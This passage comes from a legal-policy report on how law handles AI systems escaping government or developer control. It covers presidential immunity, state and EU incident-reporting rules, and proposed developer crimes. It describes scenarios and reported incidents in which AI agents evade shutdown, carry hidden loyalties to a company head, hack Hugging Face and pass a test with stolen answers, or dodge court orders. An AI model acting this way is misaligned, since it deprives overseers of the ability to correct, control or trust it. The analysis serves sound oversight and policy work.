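Even if a challenge succeeded, a judge would have to choose between leaving the vendor's system running and stopping every payment. South Africa's Constitutional Court faced this problem after it held in 2013 that the country's social security agency had unlawfully awarded a contract to Cash Paymaster Services, a private company that paid grants to millions of people. The agency promised to take over the payments by April 2017 but wasn't ready. The court had already held that a company in this role could not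 simply stop providing the service, and it ordered the company to keep paying the grants for another year. It later made the responsible minister pay part of the legal costs herself, and a magistrate convicted her of lying to the inquiry into her conduct.

That outcome was better than anything American doctrine clearly offers, but it depended on the company obeying the order and on other organisations knowing how to pay grants. Neither would be certain if the vendor owned the only working system.

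### Staff who can refuse

In September 1972 John Dean, a lawyer for President Richard Nixon, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of people who supported Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe and later gave it to congressional investigators.

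Walters could refuse, resign and testify, and he risked prison if he joined in a crime. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain how the law supports people in his position. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the limits of that right are unclear. Officials who deprive people of their constitutional rights can face prosecution. An AI system has no career or liberty to lose, so unless its designers make it refuse unlawful orders, its main reason to obey the law may be to keep the person it works for out of legal trouble.

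Some laws were written for orders given to humans. In 1998 Congress made it a crime for a president to ask "any officer or employee" of the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular person, and it required employees to report such requests. An AI system is neither an officer nor an employee, so a president who asked one to do the audit might not break this law, and no employee would know to report the request.

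Victims can also be left without compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a state prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under section 1983, a federal statute covering people who use state authority to violate someone's rights, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden did the same, he could not sue it because section 1983 applies only to persons. The state might be immune, and the medical staff would be innocent because the AI had deceived them. He could sue whoever installed the AI warden, but he would have to show more than carelessness.

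Human officials can refuse orders, but this is an uneven safeguard. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than comply, and his deputy also refused, but the third official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals still made the order notorious, and the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

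Much of this protection remains in THE OFFICIAL because the official asked his staff first. They know what he wanted and can tell a court, a newspaper or the legislature. If he had started with the AI systems, the only evidence might have been their logs. Those could be more complete than any witness's memory, but he might also control them.

### Immunity and pardons

If the official were an American president, prosecutors could seek to use Section 242 of the federal criminal code, which punishes anyone who uses official authority to wilfully deprive a person of constitutional rights. They would not need to prove force or a conspiracy, but immunity would be the main obstacle.

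In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court held that a president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as the power to pardon. For other official acts, a president has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge would not endanger the work of the executive branch. A president has no immunity for unofficial acts. Judges may not consider a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, and prosecutors may not use immune acts as evidence of other crimes.

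A president who froze opponents' bank accounts would probably be presumed immune, because presidents do freeze assets under sanctions laws. Wanting to silence the opposition would not make the act unofficial. Prosecutors could reply that Congress wrote those laws for foreign threats, and that freezing domestic politicians' accounts was so far outside the president's authority that immunity could not apply. They would have a stronger case if he altered the electoral roll, because states and counties keep the rolls in the United States and a president has no power to edit them. The Supreme Court never finally decided whether Trump's own contacts with state officials about the 2020 election were official, because the prosecution ended after he won in 2024.

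Military orders are the most disputed example. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president who secretly tells the armed forces' AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents steer the rival's self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the Trump case warned that the ruling would protect a president who ordered an assassination, but other lawyers strongly dispute that reading. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a president might give the order even if courts later rejected the immunity defence.

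The Supreme Court's ruling on presidential immunity did not give immunity to subordinates. Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, calls the threat of prosecuting them "a very powerful check" on the executive branch. An immune president who needs human help must still find people willing to risk prison. AI systems would remove that need, which makes the immunity much more dangerous than it was when the Court announced it.

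Some people could still be prosecuted, such as an aide who knowingly gave the systems access to the bank records. But under Ex parte Garland (1866), the president could pardon the aide for federal crimes any time after they were committed, even before charges were filed. He could not pardon state crimes, so a state prosecutor could still charge the aide with tampering with the roll. No court has decided whether a president can pardon himself. The Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute a sitting president, so a federal case against him would have to wait until he left office.

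Victims would probably get no damages from a president. In Nixon v. Fitzgerald (1982), an Air Force analyst said he had lost his job for telling Congress about cost overruns. The Supreme Court held that presidents are immune from damages suits over their official acts. Most other officials have a weaker immunity, which protects them unless they violate a clearly established right. But in Egbert v. Boule (2022) and Goldey v. Fields (2025), the Court also made it very hard to sue federal officials for damages under the Constitution.

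South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from criminal charges other than insurrection and treason, so prosecutors could charge Yoon before he was removed from office.

### Checks that do not depend on the official's tools

A president with obedient AI systems is still subject to the law. Congress, voters and judges can act against him whether he governs through people or software. But each of these checks also requires somebody to carry out a decision.

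| Check | What works without the president's staff | What depends on others carrying it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impeachment | The House accuses him, and two-thirds of the Senate can remove him | Soldiers, guards and AI systems must obey his successor |
| Elections | State and local officials run the vote, and his term ends on a fixed date | Clerks must restore the names of voters he removed |
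| Appropriations | Congress can refuse to vote money | The Treasury must refuse payments that Congress has not approved |
| Courts | A judge can declare his order void | Officials must comply, or marshals who work for the executive must make them |

Courts could still do a lot in THE OFFICIAL. Private banks hold the frozen accounts, so a judge could order the banks to release the money the next morning without the president's cooperation. A state judge could order a county clerk to put voters back on the roll. These orders would work because the people receiving them are human and do not answer to the president.

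Court orders to the executive itself are less certain to be obeyed. When the Supreme Court held in 1952 that President Harry Truman had unlawfully seized the country's steel mills, he returned them the same day. A president who refused such an order could once have expected some of his staff to side with the judge, who could also threaten them with jail for contempt. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a court could order an official to stop his AI agents from breaking the law, but agents not designed to respect such orders might evade them whenever they predicted that the official would not get caught.

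Congress's control of money could weaken for a similar reason. Soldiers and clerks eventually stop working if they aren't paid, but a president who has already bought the computers could keep software running for a long time with very little money for electricity and maintenance.

Kolt raises a different concern about these checks. Only a few companies make the best models, so an agent that drafts legislation and another that helps decide court cases might run on the same model and share its values and mistakes. If the president's systems used that model too, all three branches could misread a law in the same way. In THE COMPANY HEAD, their systems could also share a hidden loyalty to the head of the company. Congress and the courts could reduce this risk by using models from different developers and keeping enough staff to work without them.

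## Existing regulation of AI developers

Constitutional limits mostly bind governments, but lawmakers have also written rules for frontier AI developers. These rules mostly require developers to study their models' worst risks, publish plans for handling those risks and report serious incidents. None makes it an offence to build a model that could overpower a government.

Each law in the table below identifies the most capable models partly by the number of calculations used to train them. The California row follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The Illinois row follows the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, but its dates and penalties are those of the final version, as given in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

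| Law | Developers covered | What they must report | Maximum penalty | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
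| California SB 53 | Those training models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | The same as California | $1 million per violation, though accounts differ on repeat violations | From January 1, 2027 |
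| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | The same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |

### What the states require

California's SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach".

The statute addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if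 a human did it.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for these risks, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased models from tampering. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the authorities.

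Companies largely set their own standards. A company that promised in its framework never to release a model that had evaded shutdown could face a penalty of up to $1 million for releasing one, but the same release might be lawful if the company had promised only to review such cases carefully. That maximum is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it.

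New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write detailed rules, which could matter more than the statute's wording. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, although the governor had announced $3 million for repeat violations. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

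Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline and added an annual audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks whether the developer followed its framework and the act's other requirements, but does not assess whether the model is safe. Under the Senate's text, a privately held developer must also tell the state who owns 5% or more of it. This could help show who is in a position to control a powerful model, but it would not reveal who has secretly tampered with one.

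### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), first published by Lawfare, examines whether any of the three state laws required the hack to be reported. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, but all three define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident in that definition require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt.

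The fourth is a model that deceives its developer. A report is due only if the incident meets every part of a demanding test:

- *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.* The agents got past restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
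- *It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.* OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but it had not designed the test to make agents attack a real company, so the incident arguably meets this part.
- *The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest part to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and mass casualties were a distant possibility.

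They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke before OpenAI published its technical report. Later evidence that hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack strengthens the argument that risk had increased, but a company should not need a 91-page outside investigation to learn whether it must send the state a brief notice.

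### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU) defines risk much more broadly. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can involve harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Its introductory text mentions harm to democratic processes, models that copy themselves and problems with human control of models.

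Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose much larger fines than any American state, up to €600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible causes. A company that signs the code must always assess this risk, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company proposes its own test for this, but the Commission's AI Office can challenge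 it. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI argues that OpenAI's report does not show that the European system works well, because the duty to report has important limits. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market. A developer could argue that these duties do not cover an unreleased model in an internal test, although the code of practice asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's development.

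The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. A developer still has duties under the Act for a model that it also sells to civilians. But the Act does not cover a system custom-built for the military, which could be the most useful kind to someone planning a coup.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

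The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Of these rules, its Article 5 comes closest to describing a government losing control. It requires countries to adopt or maintain measures that seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges.

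The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence binds countries rather than companies, and it sets no fines. It covers public authorities and the contractors acting for them, but lets each country choose how to address risks from other private companies. It excludes national defence, and countries do not have to apply it to national security work, although that work must still respect democratic institutions.

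The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. Too few had done so by the end of 2025. The United States signed the treaty in 2024 but was among those that had not ratified it, so the treaty gave nobody in THE COMPANY HEAD or THE OFFICIAL a duty that an American court could enforce.

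### Federal orders and promises

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted hacking. It also asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the review is voluntary and that the order does not create a licensing requirement. The government uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, so a model that was poor at hacking but secretly loyal to its maker might never qualify. The review also comes before release, so it might not have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

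Three days later, Trump directed national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are controllable and operate lawfully. A model with a secret loyalty would fail that requirement. But the directive applies to the agencies, which can comply only if they can detect the loyalty.

In September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it directly. It might still have some legal effect because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

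The accord's board committee and auditor could make THE COMPANY HEAD's plan harder to carry out if they could examine how the company trained its models. If they saw only what he chose to show them, they would mostly make his company look more trustworthy to the ministries buying from it.

### How Washington suspended Anthropic's models

The US government has also used a compulsory power. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to that model and to Mythos 5, a more restricted one. Anthropic could not reliably distinguish foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

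The Commerce Department did not publish the order or its legal basis when it acted. The best evidence is a copy of Lutnick's letter that Bloomberg published four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that it cited two export-control provisions:

- *15 C.F.R. § 744.22*, a regulation on exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
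- *50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. In Reuters's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert said that Commerce had never before used its power over emerging technologies.

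In a letter published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House asked Commerce to confirm its authority and to say whether it had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications receive. That statement explains the procedure, but not why the two provisions would cover a chatbot.

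Harvard Law Review doubts that export rules cover foreigners' use of the AI model Fable. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. A person who asks Fable a question sees its answer, not the numerical weights that make the model work. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies can question a model many thousands of times and train a copy on the answers. But under the department's own rules, merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. Neither does sharing the machine-readable version of ordinary software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort.

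A company sued over the order on June 23, but the courts may never settle the question. On June 26 Commerce let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick later withdrew the controls completely, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports.

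The threat is still useful to the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Developers may therefore find it risky to decline a review that the law does not require.

Export controls could have kept the model in THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM away from foreign customers, and perhaps from everyone if the developer could not tell which customers were foreign. They do not let the government ban a model that only Americans use. An official like the one in THE OFFICIAL could also use them to pressure a developer. He could secretly threaten the company's foreign sales because its AI systems had refused his unlawful orders, and claim that national security required it. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models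 for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Kessler said the June order was based on the risks of the models.

### A bloodless seizure of power

THE COMPANY HEAD could easily fall below the state laws' threshold for deaths or financial damage. His model evades the control of its users, the ministries, so it meets one part of California's definition. But nobody is shot, and the definition doesn't count a government's loss of authority as damage. California's attorney general could try to reach the $1 billion threshold by counting the payments that the model stopped. The company would answer that the government still had the money, so the payments were only delayed.

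If the shutdown caused 51 serious injuries, or destroyed enough records and equipment, the harm would meet the law's threshold. Whether the law covers a coup could therefore depend on how much injury or damage the coup causes.

The threshold applies to foreseeable risks as well as harm that has already happened, so a developer should consider before release whether its model could escape a ministry's control and cause deaths on that scale. This duty is useful for an honest company, but THE COMPANY HEAD would be assessing a danger that he had created and wanted to hide.

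The EU's definition would cover his takeover much more easily because it includes threats to public security and society as a whole. The Commission could fine his company for failing to assess and reduce the risk, but a fine would be of little use unless the Commission found out before the takeover.

### Secret loyalties

No law in the table expressly forbids a secret loyalty. California's ban on false statements comes closest. If the company head stated in a published risk report that the company had checked who could control the model, while he was hiding his own control over it, the company could owe up to $1 million. But the statement would have to concern catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and he could avoid making a false statement by saying as little as possible about control.

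Developers also have to describe how they protect unreleased models from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This would clearly cover an engineer who trained a model to be loyal to a particular person or group without permission. A company head who ordered the same change could argue that it was authorised because he runs the company. A framework that required two people to approve every training run would defeat that argument, but California does not require developers to adopt one.

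A July 2025 executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy directs developers not to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order may not cover hidden obedience to one person, which is not obviously an ideological judgment, and it lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems. Extending the rule to hidden loyalties of any kind would be simple, would suit government contracts well, and would not require Congress to define a new crime.

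### The other four cases

In THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM, the developer probably did not have to report the two warnings about shutdown to California, because the model had not injured anyone and the law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. Once the system had escaped, the developer would have had to report any death or injury caused by the loss of control, such as that of a patient whom no ambulance reached. If the system had disabled only tax collection and court records, the developer might have had nothing to report unless the damage exceeded $1 billion. The EU's code would have required the developer to assess the risk of losing control before release, when the warnings were still useful.

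The harm in THE TRESPASSING AGENT is too small to fall under any of the state laws. Altering several hundred permit records did far less than $1 billion in damage, and the rules for frontier developers put no duties on the builder who used the agent.

The state laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. THE OFFICIAL's orders are unlawful, so the exclusion should not protect him, but the laws impose no duties on him because he is not a developer. His contracts with developers could also override the laws. California's statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, so a secrecy clause might block a report that the state would otherwise receive.

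The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems would help most in THE DEPENDENT AGENCY. They cover systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. A person must be able to override or reverse the system's decisions and stop it safely, and the agency must assign that job to people with the competence and authority to do it. An agency that had laid off everyone able to do this job could not comply. But the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, according to the National Law Review. American agencies would not have to follow them.

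### The case for wider disclosure

Developers know much more about their models than governments do, and incident reports are an easy way to narrow that gap. Arnold and Llerena argue that current laws require these reports too late. A government would learn of 50 deaths without a special report, but it needs one to learn that an agent escaped from a test and did little damage. Such an escape matters because the next one might be worse.

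One proposal would require developers to report an incident if it was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field or revealed a failure of safety measures. Developers would not first have to prove deception or loss of control, which may take an investigation. The rules would also cover unreleased models, which may be more capable than anything on sale and have fewer safeguards. A developer could send a short notice first and a fuller report once it had contained the problem.

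California's reporting form covers little more than a date, an explanation of why the incident qualifies and a short description. Arnold and Llerena want officials to find out how hard the test environment was to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how long the company took to notice. OpenAI took several weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which is a good argument for asking the last question. According to LawAI, Arnold has since said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

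Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that has to report only the risks it assesses can save itself trouble by assessing fewer. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum standards for assessments and let companies combine some reports anonymously. A related model comes from American aviation, where a pilot who reports an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Similar protection would suit small escapes by AI systems during testing, but would be too lenient for a manager who had ignored two written warnings.

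### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and it protects companies too. Developers could use it to challenge a duty to publish their views on catastrophic risk.

Courts readily accept some compulsory disclosures. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Court reasoned that the state could make him disclose factual, uncontroversial information about his services if the rule was reasonable and not too burdensome. But in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court held that California probably could not make pregnancy centres that opposed abortion tell women about state-funded abortions.

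Two federal appeals decisions from 2024 give AI developers an argument against reporting and assessment requirements. In X Corp. v. Bonta, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In NetChoice v. Bonta, it blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought both laws probably forced companies to give opinions on disputed subjects.

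A developer could say the same about SB 53, because experts disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. California would reply that it is asking about the safety of the company's own product, as it might ask a chemical manufacturer, and not about what users should be allowed to read. This distinguishes the law from those in both Ninth Circuit cases. The state also lets each developer choose its own methods and thresholds, so it does not require anyone to declare a model dangerous.

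The duty to report incidents is easier to defend in court than the duty to publish risk assessments, because a report such as "Our agent entered another company's server on July 9" states a fact and goes to an emergency office rather than on the company's website. The reporting duty becomes more vulnerable if the company must first decide whether the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is partly an opinion. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to require reports of certain events regardless of what they demonstrate might therefore survive a challenge more easily than the present law. If a court struck down the duty to publish risk assessments, SB 53 provides that its other requirements would remain in force.

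## Proposed crimes for AI developers

A developer can comply with every disclosure law and still release a dangerous model. The proposals in this table would punish developers for what their systems do. None is law, and important details are undecided. The rows on the bill by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) are based on MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, and the Florida row is based on CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

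| Proposal | Prohibited conduct | Mental state | Defence | Penalty | Possible defendants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slabe | Developing and deploying an AI system that causes harm above a set threshold | None | Reasonable precautions, which the company must prove | Not set | Companies |
| Hawley–Murphy, developers | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking on an AI agent | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | No separate defence reported | Prison for executives, according to Murphy | Companies and executives |
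| Hawley–Murphy, operators | Running an AI agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Knowingly running it, plus recklessness | None reported | Penalties under the hacking statute | Anyone who runs an agent |
| Krook | Creating an AI agent that causes large-scale harm to society | None | None specified | Not set | Developers |
| Florida | Owning, controlling or distributing an AI product that participates in a crime | Undecided | Undecided | Fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor, suspension of business in the state | Companies |

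### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe bases his proposed offence on section 199 of the United Kingdom's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A large organisation breaks that section if an employee, or someone else acting for it, commits fraud to benefit it. If a salesman at a furniture chain lies about fire tests to sell more sofas, the chain is guilty, even if no director knew, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud. It only has to show that this is more likely than not. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

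Section 199 would not cover a runaway AI system, because a person still has to commit fraud. Slabe removes the underlying crime and puts harm in its place, so a court would never have to decide whether software had committed an offence. A trial would have three steps:

1. Prosecutors prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. They do not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
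2. They prove that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company counts as deployment, so the offence could cover the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.
3. The company is guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions, and exercised due diligence, to stop the system from causing such harm or materially helping someone else to cause it.

Slabe considered leaving out the defence. He is sympathetic to strict liability for compensating victims, and thinks it may suit minor offences such as missing a reporting deadline. But a criminal conviction publicly condemns a company, and that condemnation would mean less if the company could have shown it had done everything right. He also worries that convicting careful developers would discourage useful work. Transporting nuclear waste serves one narrow purpose, so deterring some of it does society little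 harm, whereas AI has many beneficial uses.

The company would have to prove that it took precautions, because it holds the evidence. This would also give it a reason to keep records, because without them it would struggle to show that it had been careful.

Slabe's American precedents are weaker than his British one. Federal law makes it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over a failure of this kind. But prosecutors have to prove wilfulness, whereas Slabe describes his own offence as essentially one of negligence, with the burden of proof reversed. A developer would argue that Congress had relabelled part of the crime as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in Patterson v. New York (1977), in which a murder defendant had to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. But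 it warned that the Constitution limits how far legislatures can shift the burden of proof to defendants in this way.

Slabe expects few convictions and mainly wants to change how companies behave. After a conviction, a court could order a company to withdraw a model or run a safety programme under supervision. He does not set the threshold for harm, though the choice would matter a great deal if a government lost control. If Congress copied California's threshold for catastrophic risk, a system could stop tax collection for a month without making its developer guilty.

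### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no offence of recklessly or negligently breaking into a computer. Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on October 1, 2026, would create something close to one.

Accounts differ on what would make a developer guilty. MeriTalk reports that having had reason to know that its agent could hack would be enough. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote shortly before the announcement that prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crime and fail to build reasonable safeguards. A company that never tested its agent for hacking ability might be guilty under the first version but not the second.

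Leading developers could rarely use that excuse, because they test for hacking themselves. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, so a trial would probably depend on its safeguards. Prosecutors would say that OpenAI had deliberately left some off. The company could answer that the closed test environment was itself a safeguard, which it had reasonably expected to contain the models. Earlier escapes would weaken that answer. Independent researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to an attack in May on RubyGems, a software registry, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI says it is investigating.

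The test for operators needs careful drafting. MeriTalk describes a person who knowingly runs an agent "that recklessly causes" damage. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a court would have to find that software had a guilty mind, or ignore the word and convict people who did not know what their agent was doing. Hawley's own description avoids this problem by saying that users would be liable when they deploy agents recklessly.

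The bill would also let the attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop developers and operators from committing hacking offences. While an agent was still out of control, such a lawsuit could be more useful than a prosecution.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that amending the hacking statute might not help, because such laws are supposed to be technology neutral. Congress could partly meet this objection by making it a crime to recklessly run any program that breaks into other people's computers, without mentioning AI. The offence would cover both AI agents and simple worms like the one Robert Morris released in 1988.

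The bill was still a proposal in November, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

### Krook's offences and Florida's plan

Krook would make developers strictly liable for AI agents that harm whole societies, economies or infrastructures. He considers such harms serious enough to count as wrongs "against the State as a whole", so his proposal is closer than the others to the older crimes against governments. He models it on the law for chemical manufacturers, who can be guilty when their chemicals get into rivers or the air even if they were careful. He concedes that developers, despite long research, have not managed to stop users from getting round their models' safeguards. A company could therefore be convicted even after taking every known precaution.

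Krook also proposes offences for people other than developers. Users, and people whom AI agents hire, would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards could be a separate crime, although he admits that this might criminalise researchers who do so to find flaws.

On September 8, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a plan for criminal penalties against AI companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes. His office is investigating whether ChatGPT helped a man plan a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Prosecutors allege that the chatbot told him when the student union would be busiest, according to Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), but nobody has proved this in court. Uthmeier acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company behind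 bars" and said he was examining how much executives knew, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

He had not drafted the law when he announced it, and the legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* notes that he has not explained how prosecutors would decide whether a chatbot "participated" in a crime. If answering a factual question is enough, a company could be guilty whenever its chatbot's answer helped someone commit a crime. If the company must also have known what the user was planning, the new crime would add little to existing law on aiding and abetting.

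Florida's plan is separate from the Stop Rogue AI Act, a federal bill described in *Congress Is Building the Scaffolding* (Nair, 2026). The bill would set technical standards for AI agents, including tamper-proof logs. Such logs could help investigators establish what an agent did, but the standards would not make its developer criminally liable.

A much narrower offence has advanced further in Congress. The GUARD Act would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others. A Senate committee approved it unanimously, according to Sen. Josh Hawley's office. Legislators may find it easier to agree on a crime when the harm and the victims are specific.

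### A crime of endangering government control

None of these proposals directly protects a government's ability to govern. A legislature could create a separate offence for that, without using the law of treason. The definition below is an analysis of what the offence would need, and is not taken from any existing proposal. Prosecutors would have to prove each element:

- *A defined act.* The defendant trained, altered, released or ran a highly capable AI system, or switched off one of its safeguards.
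- *A listed public function.* The statute would name the functions it protects, such as collecting taxes, paying benefits, running courts and elections, dispatching emergency services and commanding the armed forces.
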